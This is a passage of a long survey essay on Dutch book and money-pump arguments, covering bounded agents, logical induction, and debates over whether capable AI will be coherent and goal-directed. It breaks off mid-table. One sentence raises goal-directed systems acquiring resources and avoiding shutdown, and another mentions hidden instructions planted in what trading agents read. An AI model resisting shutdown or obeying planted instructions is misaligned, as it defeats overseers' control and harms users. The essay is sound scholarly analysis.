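Briggs's point about inference and planning applies more strongly within one long context, because the model's later answers build on its earlier conclusions. The same is true to some extent when a model keeps notes for later sessions, as Easwaran and Stern suggest forgetful people should. But much depends on what the notes contain. If the model records only that its credence in rain is 0.6, the next context will lack the conditional credences needed to update that number when the barometer falls.

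## Agents with limited computation, 1967 to 2026

The example of rain and a barometer has only four possible combinations, so anyone can check by hand whether an agent's credences in them are coherent. Most agents have credences in thousands of related claims, and nobody has worked out all the logical connections between those claims. A bounded agent, meaning one with limited time, memory and computing power, may be open to a Dutch book that it has no practical way of finding.

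### Losing to a better calculator

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) discusses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't computed the digit might sensibly give this claim credence 0.1, since there are ten possible digits. But if the claim is true, arithmetic guarantees it, so in standard logic "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A coherent agent is at least as confident in what a claim implies as in the claim itself, so it must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the agent must give it credence 0.

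Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience. It requires credence 1 in every logical truth, including those nobody has yet proved. Restricting the second axiom to the truths of propositional logic would permit credence 0.1 that the digit is 7, but the agent could still face a certain loss. If the digit is 7, someone who has computed it can buy a $1 bet on 7 from the agent for 10 cents. The agent then loses 90 cents in every possible outcome, because the digit is 7 in all of them. The agent cannot protect itself by checking each claim before it sets a price because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no procedure can decide for every sentence whether it is a logical truth.

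This loss seems less damning than the loss on rain, because the bettor profits only by knowing something the agent doesn't. Harman and Kaplan made the same complaint about Lewis's argument.

Hacking proposed a weaker test, also in 1967. As Garrabrant and colleagues describe it, the rule about implications applies only once the agent has proved that one claim implies the other. A bounded agent can meet this standard, but it gives little guidance before the agent finds a proof. An agent that has proved nothing about the digit could have credence 0.9 that it is a 7, although 0.1 is plainly more sensible. In 1990, the philosopher Ellery Eells found flaws in Hacking's solution but agreed that the Dutch book test needed weakening.

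Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara pointed out in 1979 that the bettor has limits too. Even an agent that must post prices and accept every bet at them may never be offered a Dutch book, because constructing one may require knowing a very complicated logical truth.

If the bettor does know the truth, an agent can lose more money by quoting its credence as its price than by quoting a different price. For example, an agent with credence 0.1 that the digit is a 7 might have to price a bet that pays $1 if it is. The bettor will buy the bet if the digit is a 7 and sell it to the agent if it isn't. At a price of $0.10, the agent expects to lose 0.1 × $0.90 + 0.9 × $0.10 = $0.18. At a price of $0, it loses $1 if the digit is a 7 and nothing otherwise, so it expects to lose $0.10. Credence 0.1 still fits the agent's evidence better than credence 0. Pressure from bettors like this would therefore teach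 an agent to post extreme prices, but not necessarily to have better-founded credences.

### Why coherence is hard to check

Checking an agent's credences for coherence is also hard when they cover only a finite list of everyday, non-mathematical claims. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, gives the example of a doctor who thinks that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, and who finds each gene in 60% of patients.

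An agent that accepts both will have six credences about the next patient. For each of the three genes, it has credence 0.6 that the patient has that gene. For each pair of genes, it has credence 1 that the patient has at least one of the two. These credences are incoherent, though not obviously so. A patient with at least one gene from every pair has at least two of the three genes, so the expected number of genes must be at least 2, but the three credences of 0.6 imply an expected number of 1.8.

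The bettor pays the agent $1.80 in total for a $1 bet on each gene, and charges the agent $3.00 in total for a $1 bet on each pair.

| Genes the patient has | Agent owes on the genes | Agent collects on the pairs | Agent's net cost at the start | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $1.20 | −$1.20 |
| One | $1.00 | $2.00 | $1.20 | −$0.20 |
| Two | $2.00 | $3.00 | $1.20 | −$0.20 |
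| Three | $3.00 | $3.00 | $1.20 | −$1.20 |

Three genes can be present or absent in eight combinations. Each additional gene doubles that number, and 300 genes have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The agent's credences are coherent if a total probability of 1 can be divided among the combinations so that the probability of every claim equals the agent's credence in it.

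This problem is NP-complete. A "yes" answer always has a short proof, because if an agent's k credences are coherent, at most k + 1 of the combinations are enough to produce them. Anyone given those combinations and their probabilities can quickly check that they produce the credences, however many other combinations exist. The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem whose "yes" answers have short proofs, because when every credence is 1, it becomes the famously difficult problem of deciding whether all the claims can be true together. Nobody knows a method that answers every such question in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

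Finger notes that checking coherence can be hard even for kinds of claims whose consistency is easy to check. Some versions of the problem with conditional credences, which an agent needs for updating, seem even harder.

No known method gives a short proof for every "no" answer. A bettor might therefore have a set of bets that wins in every outcome, with no practical way to confirm it. This difficulty arises in the hardest cases, but many cases are easy. The gene example takes one line of arithmetic once someone thinks of counting genes per patient.

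### Measuring how far an agent falls short

If full coherence is out of reach, it matters how incoherent an agent is. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures this by the guaranteed profit, which is the most that a bettor can be sure of winning from the agent per unit of total stake, where a bet's stake is the amount it pays if it wins. The measure is per unit of stake because a bettor can multiply any loss by raising the stakes.

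Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. A bettor sells it one bet on each outcome. Each bet pays $0.50 if it wins, so the total stake is $1. The agent pays $0.30 + $0.25 = $0.55 and gets back $0.50 whatever the weather, so the bettor is guaranteed a profit of $0.05.

The guaranteed profit per dollar staked always equals the largest gap between the agent's credences and the nearest coherent ones. The nearest coherent credences here are 0.55 and 0.45, and each is 0.05 away. The profit can't be larger than the gap because the bettor couldn't be sure of winning anything at the coherent prices, and changing each price by at most 0.05 gains the bettor at most 5 cents per dollar staked. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem from game theory to prove that a bettor can always get the full amount. In the gene example, the bettor makes 20 cents on a total stake of $6, or about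 3.3 cents per dollar. The nearest coherent credences are about 0.633 in each gene and 0.967 in each pair.

Adding claims can't reduce the bettor's guaranteed profit, because the bettor can ignore them. A low guaranteed profit may therefore mean only that nobody has asked about the claims that would raise it.

According to Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane introduced measures of incoherence in 2002. The philosopher Julia Staffel has since developed the idea that incoherence comes in degrees, and in 2017 she and Glauber De Bona examined whether an agent benefits from being only approximately coherent.

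One kind of partial repair is certain to make an agent's credences more accurate. The Brier score is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. If an agent moves from credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain to 0.55 and 0.45, its total score falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if it rains, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. Dragonevskiy extends this result to agents that enforce only some of the requirements of coherence. Moving to the nearest credences that meet those requirements, measured by squared distance, improves the agent's total Brier score in every possible outcome.

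Moving to coherent credences other than the nearest ones can worsen an agent's Brier score. An agent that moved from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.5 would become coherent, but its score would worsen from 0.41 to 0.5 if it rained. A better Brier score also doesn't always mean more right answers. If an agent has credence 0.6 in a true claim under one wording and 0.1 under another, averaging them to 0.35 improves its total score but puts both credences below 0.5, so it is now wrong under both wordings instead of one.

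Dragonevskiy repaired a small language model's answers without retraining it. The repair raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on claims paired with their negations, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on claims paired with paraphrases.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit forever

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built a theory around a weaker Dutch book test of the kind that Hacking and Eells had called for. Their reasoner posts prices each day for sentences in a formal language, while a slow theorem prover publishes its results. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader may compute for longer each day, but its running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, which is the usual definition of efficient computation.

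We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that the theorems published so far allow. The trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 on ten shares that are now worth $1 each. From then on, it makes 50 cents a day at no further risk.

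A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit to make unlimited profits at limited risk. It may still accept some Dutch books, even a thousand of them.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such prices. The program works through a list of all the efficient traders, adding more each day, and gives each of them budgets. It combines their orders into those of one large trader, then searches for prices at which that trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, whatever the truth is. The large trader's total gain therefore stays below $1.

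The proof requires traders' orders to change smoothly as prices change. Without this rule, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents would have no stable price, because traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why such a reasoner must learn. If an efficient method can find a pattern in logic, an efficient trader can profit from it until the prices reflect the pattern. In the limit, the prices are coherent, with every theorem at $1 and every refutable sentence at $0.

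The reasoner also learns some patterns long before it can prove them. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes far longer to run on each new input, then by day n the prices of the three possible outputs for input n will add up to nearly $1, even if running the program on that input would take years. Similarly, if no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. This matches the sensible credence of 10%, which here follows from the ban on exploitation.

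The connection with Bayesian updating is looser. A logical inductor changes its prices by thinking, with no new observation to conditionalize on. But its conditional prices given a new axiom, calculated with the usual ratio, also form a logical inductor. Early on, this ratio can exceed 1, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 1. In their example, a reasoner on day 17 prices "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which would make the probability of A given B equal to 12. In the long run, a logical inductor also satisfies something close to Reflection, because its price for a sentence approaches what it expects its later price to be.

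These are all guarantees about the long run. If we set every price to 0 on day 23, the reasoner would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can't make unlimited profits from one bad day, or from any finite number of them. Any finite record of prices is therefore compatible with the theory, so no test of a real system could show that the system violates it.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable rule can give a time by which a logical inductor will price each provable sentence close to $1, because such a rule would let us decide which sentences are provable. They say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. A logical inductor also doesn't choose what to think about. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage had asked for a theory of probability that took account of the effort of thinking, and logical induction doesn't provide one.

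### Traders who can combine only a few claims

Limiting how many claims a trader can combine also weakens the test, and it gives a standard that an agent can meet or fail today. Dragonevskiy considers traders who can bet on at most k claims at once, in groups that fit a rule of inference. For example, a trader with k = 2 can bet on a claim and its negation, and one with k = 3 can also bet on two claims and their conjunction.

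Dragonevskiy proves that the most such a trader can be sure of winning, per unit staked, equals the largest incoherence within any permitted group. These traders have no guaranteed win exactly when every permitted group is coherent on its own, a condition known as k-local consistency. Dragonevskiy presents only the link between limited traders and levels of consistency as new, not the underlying mathematics.

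In the example of the doctor's three genes, any five of the six credences are coherent, so a local check that covers only five misses the incoherence. A trader who can combine at most five of the claims therefore has no Dutch book, but a trader who can combine all six makes at least 20 cents.

In return, local consistency takes much less computation to check. A thousand claims contain about 166 million groups of three, and each group has at most eight combinations of true and false. A computer can check them all. For groups of any fixed size k, the work grows only as a fixed power of the number of claims.

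Small local errors can still add up over a long argument. Suppose an agent starts from one premise and adds another at each step, with credence 0.99 in every premise. At each step, its credence in the result may be up to 0.005 lower than coherence allows. By another of Dragonevskiy's theorems, its credence in the conclusion after ten steps must be at least 0.99 − 10 × (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.84. After 66 steps the minimum is 0, so local checks no longer put a useful lower limit on its credence in the conclusion.

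### The standard that remains

Limits on computation defeat the argument that real agents should be fully coherent. No agent with limited computation can be fully coherent in general, and it isn't irrational to fail at something impossible. Agents can still be held to a weaker standard, which is that they shouldn't be open to a Dutch book they could have found with a reasonable amount of work. This standard rules out credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, but it allows a credence of 0.1 that an unknown digit of π has a particular value. It is vague about cases in between, such as the genes.

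Whether exploitation will make agents coherent depends as much on the bettors' abilities as on the agent's. If bettors only compare each claim with its negation, an agent that has made those pairs consistent faces no pressure to fix anything else. As computing gets cheaper, bettors can search larger groups of claims and find more Dutch books. Developers can also do this search themselves and train a model against an artificial trader. The agent can check more of its own claims too, so it isn't obvious which side gains. Either way, agents are under pressure to remove only the incoherence that somebody can find, and some will always remain.

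Lewis's argument for conditionalization still applies to an agent with limited computation if the credences the argument uses are coherent. Lewis assumed that the agent starts with coherent credences, and no bounded agent has coherent credences about everything. But his bettor uses only the agent's credences about the barometer and the rain. If those are coherent and the agent plans to ignore the barometer, the bettor can find a Dutch book against it with a few lines of arithmetic, so a lack of computing power doesn't excuse the plan. An agent that changes its credence in a digit of π by calculating the digit does have that excuse, because only a logically omniscient agent would have had nothing to calculate.

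## The prediction that capable AI will not be exploitable, 2007 to 2023

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro took the kind of argument that Ramsey, de Finetti and Lewis had applied to how a rational agent should think, and used it to predict how future machines would behave. He predicted that any AI system of the time, whether it ran on neural networks, evolutionary algorithms, theorem provers or something else, would become the rational agent of economics textbooks once it could redesign itself. Such an agent has one consistent set of preferences and one set of probabilities. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he added that it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, which here amounts to conditionalization.

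Economists had usually derived this agent from axioms that a rational person is supposed to accept. Omohundro thought this a poor basis for a forecast, because a machine that developed in some complicated way need not obey those axioms. The stronger argument, he said, is that breaking them wastes resources. Almost any goal a system might have requires space, time, matter and energy, and he called anything that uses these up with no benefit by the system's own standards a "vulnerability". Dutch books and circular preferences are both examples. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving from one city to the next.

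He also answered the worry that no clever bettor may ever turn up. He argued that a self-improving system would search its own design for every vulnerability, including those that nobody had exploited yet. By contrast, natural selection acts only on situations that actually arise, and competitors in a market punish only the mistakes they have found. His example was a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival. It attacked the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed this habit if birds had evolved among shiny bumpers.

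So his forecast depends less on bettors than on the system inspecting itself. It is also conditional, since he said in 2008 that a system would remove its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Much of the later argument is about how many resources this would take.

### Paying to go in circles

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off according to its own preferences, even though those preferences permit each trade. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion.

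1. They are about to get a slice of mushroom pizza, and pay a penny to have pineapple instead.
2. The seller offers to swap the pineapple for onions at no charge, and they accept.
3. The seller offers to swap the onions for mushrooms at no charge, and they accept.

They now have the slice they started with and one penny less. If their preferences stay the same, the seller can start again.

The pizza eater violates one of the four axioms of expected-utility theory:

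- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the alternative is the same in both gambles.

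John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences satisfy axioms like these behaves as if it maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Such an agent is an expected-utility maximiser even if it does no calculation.

A money pump against someone who violates independence takes only two trades. Suppose you prefer a trip to Rome to a trip to Paris, but prefer a 50% chance of Paris to a 50% chance of Rome. You hold a ticket that pays for Rome if a coin lands heads, and you pay a penny to exchange it for one that pays for Paris. If the coin lands heads, you pay another penny to go to Rome instead. You end up with what the original ticket would have given you, minus one or two pennies. You could escape by predicting the second trade, as with a Dutch book over time, but more elaborate pumps also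 work against agents with foresight. Gustafsson (2022) defends all four axioms with arguments of this kind.

Yudkowsky puts less weight on the person running the pump. In another of his examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and three, and she could have done that with three strangers who had never met, without anyone planning it. He calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better.

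He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that if a powerful AI goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard even for it, humans won't be able to spot the circles either, so the AI will look coherent to us. This forecast is more careful than the one from 2007. It may be enough for people who want to predict what such a system will do to them, but it doesn't imply that the system is safe from other machines that can find what humans miss.

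### Two premises

In 2023 the philosopher Adam Bales set out the argument as explicit premises, in order to reject it. The first premise is that an exploitability argument supports each of the four axioms, so that anyone who violates one of them is open to trades that guarantee a loss. The second is that AI systems about as capable as humans, or more so, will not be exploitable in this way. Together they imply that such systems will satisfy all four axioms and behave as expected-utility maximisers. (Bales also doubts that this would tell us much, because the description can be made to fit any behaviour.)

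The first premise fails for the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would take B for certain over a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Let A be $1,000, B be $500, and C be a catastrophe. The agent holds a gamble that almost certainly pays $1,000 but has a tiny chance of the catastrophe, and it can exchange the gamble for a certain $999.99. It prefers $999.99 to $500, and $500 to the gamble, so it makes the exchange and gives up a penny of the likely payoff.

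The agent will pay that penny to remove a 10% chance of the catastrophe, a 1% chance, or a one-in-a-trillion chance. An expected-utility maximiser would have a threshold. If it valued avoiding the catastrophe at $1 million, for example, it would pay a penny only to remove a risk greater than one in 100 million. The first agent's lack of a threshold may be foolish, but it doesn't expose the agent to a *guaranteed* loss, because each penny removes a real risk and is well spent if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened.

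Bales doubts one can claim that capable systems will avoid this near-exploitation too. A system built to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and it would then pay some fixed price to remove any chance of that suffering, however small. This wouldn't make the system easy to exploit. If a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it would still have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether there was a better use for the £100.

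The gap over continuity seems fairly minor. Theorists have models of agents that satisfy the other axioms without continuity, and Bales is also willing to keep it as a simplifying assumption, provided that nobody claims to have derived it from exploitability. Whether a money pump supports completeness is a separate dispute. The second premise matters more because the forecast depends on it.

### Why a capable system might stay exploitable

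There is a reasonable case for the second premise. Developers work to make their systems more competent and discard the weaker ones, and AI systems increasingly help with this work. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this process should make systems less exploitable. Bales prefers this argument to the one in which a system rewrites itself, because he isn't sure that systems will do that.

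He agrees that the pressure exists but thinks it has less effect than it appears to. A system loses something only if there is actually somebody who knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them, and can supply the goods. If the cycle involves a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can run the money pump.

Exploiters can also use methods that work against someone with perfectly coherent preferences. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than the person they trade with, and states make threats. A system that removed every cycle from its preferences would still lose its money to a good liar, so it might do better to put that effort into detecting lies or learning about financial markets. Removing the cycles would also take a lot of computation for any agent with preferences over a detailed picture of the world.

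The last drawback he identifies is that becoming coherent means giving up something the system now wants. Suppose an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is designing its successor. To give the successor transitive preferences, it must change at least one of these, say by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C. But the original system prefers C to A, so by the original system's standards the successor will be paying to make things worse. Changing either of the other preferences creates the same problem. This argument assumes that the system cares about outcomes in the same way whoever brings them about.

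*AI prediction case study 5*, an early reply to Omohundro by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that an expected-utility maximiser would find small avoidable losses intolerable, but an agent that isn't one yet has no reason to. Such an agent might even think it dangerous to become a maximiser, since a maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out, and the agent may not understand its own values well enough to write them all down. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they don't generally lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick.

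Bales also points to company boards. They operate under strong commercial pressure, and many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each director's ranking is consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. In principle, a consultant who charged a fee for each change of plan could keep the board switching forever. Companies still vote this way, presumably because such exploitation is rare or because the benefits of voting outweigh the risk.

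The example shows that competition can leave a cycle in place for a long time. But a board meets perhaps once a month, controls its own agenda, and would notice repeated fees. An AI agent that answers thousands of offers an hour, from anybody, without remembering the last one, is much easier to exploit. The example is therefore stronger evidence about agents that outsiders can't easily trade with than about agents that companies deploy to customers.

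### Pressure toward approximate immunity

Bales still accepts a weaker claim. He thinks development will push capable systems closer to being unexploitable than they would otherwise have been, though not necessarily very close. He expects this mainly in situations the systems are likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk.

A recent result suggests why a system might reasonably stop short. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the largest share of an agent's wealth that a bettor can be sure of taking with Lewis's kind of book, when the agent can never owe more than it has. Compare the agent's present forecast with the average of the forecasts it will make after updating, and let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. The bettor can take at most

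D / (1 + D).

The agent that ignores the barometer currently has credence 0.6 in rain. Its later credence will be 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, which averages 0.5, so D is 0.1 and the bettor can take about 9% of its wealth. If the agent instead moved to 0.78 when the barometer fell, just short of the correct 0.8, D would be 0.01 and the bettor could take about 1%. Fixing large errors therefore brings most of the benefit of coherence, and the small errors that remain may take far more work to find.

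AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, lists the conditions under which the threat of loss would change a system from within. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, the realistic loss must be big enough to be worth attention, and the system must treat that loss as a reason to change. An agent that pays to trade an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple approves of every trade, and it could conclude that the whole sequence was worth the money. AI Impacts accepts that there is some pressure toward coherence but adds that it may often be too weak to matter. When developers detect the inconsistency and alter the system themselves, they can also supply the motive, but they want the system to serve their own preferences, so they make it coherent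 only as far as those preferences are.

### Agents that trade, buy and negotiate

If the weaker claim is right, its effects should appear first in AI agents that handle money among strangers. Such agents now exist, and their choices are exploitable in some ways. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes 2025 work in which Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper constructed Dutch books and money pumps against language models. Andrews and Sarkar also found that models' forecasts were open to Dutch books. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas each. Choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of the 60 pairings of model and set, and no model's choices did so in all 12 sets.

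Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that works by predicting the next word will have this problem. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 as the answer to "is A true?", 0.4 for "is B true?" and 0.8 for "is A or B true?". These probabilities are coherent, but if the model always outputs the likelier answer, it will deny A, deny B, and affirm that one of them is true. Goldstein extends this to forecasts and choices, and concludes that language models will always be open to Dutch books and money pumps across separate prompts, though perhaps not within a single conversation. He also suggests using money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI. This would fail if the AI or its developers had already found a way to refuse the trades, and the prediction is that they will find one.

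Traders capable of exploiting mistakes also exist. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which language models traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. As the models' share of the market grew, the price followed the asset's underlying value more closely, because the models detected gaps between the two and traded against them. An exploiter needs this skill, although random traders are easier to beat than an agent whose cycle the exploiter must first discover.

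Negotiation seems harder. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it early and accurately but did not reliably get better deals. They often made offers the other side would value without securing anything they valued in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. An agent that can't use a plain description of its opponent's preferences is unlikely to find a cycle in them.

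The clearest evidence of exploitable inconsistency comes from tests of AI shopping agents. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested agents in a simulated online store and found that, all else equal, a product's position on the page could change whether an agent chose it. The effect differed between models and persisted when the researchers changed the prompts or replaced the page with a plain ranked list of data. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) builds such findings into a market simulation, where a good position adds up to 1.30 to a product's score, while quality and price together can change it by only about 0.15. These numbers are modelling assumptions, not measurements of a real market.

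An agent that favours the product at the top of a page will choose A over B on one page and B over A on another. If it could return its purchases for a small fee, whoever controlled the page could keep reordering the products and collect the fee each time. But a shopping agent usually buys once and leaves. A simpler way for sellers to gain is to get a worse or more expensive product into the favoured position, and *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* finds that sellers can target AI buyers strategically.

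Other losses have even less to do with incoherence. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI agents bargained with each other over consumer goods, and users with weaker agents lost significant amounts to those with stronger ones. A perfectly coherent agent would lose too if it haggled badly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes how attackers can also plant false information or hidden instructions in what a trading agent reads. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) proposes measuring such failures in procurement by comparing an agent's deals with those of ideal Bayesian bargainers, and by recording how much value the agent gives up to the other side and when it accepts a deal worse than no deal.

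There is little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 that anyone has profited by leading a deployed agent through a cycle of preferences. Most recorded money pumps are demonstrations by researchers. This fits Bales's view that exploiters have easier methods, but supports it only weakly, because victims may not notice or report their losses, and many agents have had little money to lose. An AI agent that offered to trade with anyone at posted prices would probably attract the same kind of trader as Polymarket.

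Even where the pressure is real, it need not produce coherent preferences. The owner of a shopping agent that favours the top of the page could shuffle the products before the agent sees them. Sellers would then gain nothing by competing for the top position, but the agent's choice between A and B would still depend on their order.

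## Whether coherence would make a system pursue goals, 2018 to 2026

Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's credences but not its goals, and they don't require it to have any. Two agents with identical credences could pursue opposite goals. A weather program that only answers questions could pass every Dutch book test. Its credences could satisfy the probability axioms, and it could conditionalize perfectly whenever the barometer fell, without preferring rain or dry weather.

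People who worry about advanced AI mostly worry about systems that pursue goals. A system is goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Such a system would have some reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. Predicting these goals from exploitability requires an argument about preferences. Omohundro and Yudkowsky used money pump arguments for this, and since 2018 critics have disputed both what they prove and what would follow if they worked.

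### The robot that only twitches

Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for finding one. Take an agent's complete policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history of the universe, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that twitches left, left and then right scores 3 out of 3 on its own utility function, and any other sequence would score less. The robot therefore maximises expected utility and nobody can money-pump it, even though it has no goal in the ordinary sense. Another of Shah's examples is an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A".

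The recipe works because the utility function covers whole histories and not just final outcomes. For the same reason, an apparent money pump can be consistent with an agent's preferences. Omohundro's driver, who keeps circling between the same three cities, may enjoy driving. If we see only an agent's behaviour, and allow it to care about any feature of a history, we can never show that it is incoherent.

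Shah claims only that we cannot infer goals from intelligence and coherence alone. He agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent agent that only twitches. He also thinks that an agent with an explicitly stored utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function simple enough to store probably describes a goal.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts that every object in the universe maximises some function of this kind, but argues that if it is a *good idea* to model a system as a maximiser, the system will seem goal-directed to whoever is modelling it. If we treat a chess program as trying to win, we can predict that it will take a free queen. We can't write down the twitcher's function until we know every twitch, so we can't use it to predict anything. This is a fair reply, but it means that we have to study the particular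 system to find out whether it will seem goal-directed, because we can't infer that from the theorem alone.

### Caring only about how things end

Expected-utility maximisation rules out more behaviour if the agent cares only about outcomes. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) proves this for a world without uncertainty, in which an agent takes a fixed number of steps and only the final state has value.

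Suppose the states are three rooms, and a robot can go from any room to any other in one step but always stays where it starts. If it is doing as well as possible, the kitchen must be at least as good as the study, because the robot stays in the kitchen when it starts there. The study must be at least as good as the kitchen for the same reason. The same argument applies to the third room, so all three rooms must have the same value, and the robot is a maximiser only in the trivial sense that every choice is equally good. If the robot instead always comes within 1 unit of the best value it could reach, the values of any two rooms can differ by at most 1.

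This proof involves no trader, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone would bother to exploit the robot. But it assumes that the agent values only final states. If we allow rewards along the way, every policy is optimal for some set of rewards, as in Shah's recipe. One reader objected that the proof assumes most of what coherence theorems are supposed to show, which is that an agent has a utility function over outcomes. The reply was that any system that can make and carry out long-term plans must be steering things far away from itself, and so must approximately maximise something less trivial.

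That reply is plausible for systems that carry out long-term plans, but it assumes the planning. The proof also fails when the agent is unsure of the state of the world, which is when the agent would need credences.

### A force toward goals

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts objects that Shah's argument sets too strict a test, because coherence might make some behaviour much more likely even if it rules none out. An observer can always invent a utility function under which an agent's behaviour is coherent. But if that function doesn't match the agent's real preferences, the agent may still have a reason to change itself, or its developers may have a reason to change it.

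Her example is an assistant that arranges a gym membership:

1. It agrees to a membership at $5 a week.
2. It upgrades to one at $7 a week, which adds morning classes.
3. It accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings.

The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the classes. Some utility function makes this sequence ideal. But if the assistant actually wants better memberships and wants the user to keep their money, and weighs the two differently at each step, then it is wasting the user's money by its own standards.

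Grace expects that repairing such an agent would make it less conflicted but otherwise change it little. If an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, she thinks it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a taste for some elaborate sequence of purchases. A repaired agent would also stop undoing its own work, and so have more effect on the world. A company that tries to expand into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its main business the next makes little progress toward either goal. Pressure toward coherence is therefore probably also pressure toward goal-directedness.

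She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Some odd preferences are also coherent, so they give an agent no reason of its own to change. For example, an agent might value a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. Its owner may still object. If the owner wouldn't give thirteen blue balls for a red one, and the agent gives fifteen because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better.

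### What the cited theorems prove

Grace's agent with the red balls is vulnerable to a simple money pump. A trader can sell it a red ball for fifteen blue balls and buy the ball back for ten, and the agent has no objection to either trade. Grace expects it to settle on one price. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that an agent like this can avoid the loss without changing its preferences.

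Thornley's post, *There are no coherence theorems*, starts by complaining that writers on AI safety have often cited theorems which supposedly show that any agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. He looked up the theorems and found that none of them shows this.

| Theorem | What it proves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms | Any mention of losses or exploitation |
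| Savage | A similar result, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Any mention of losses or exploitation |
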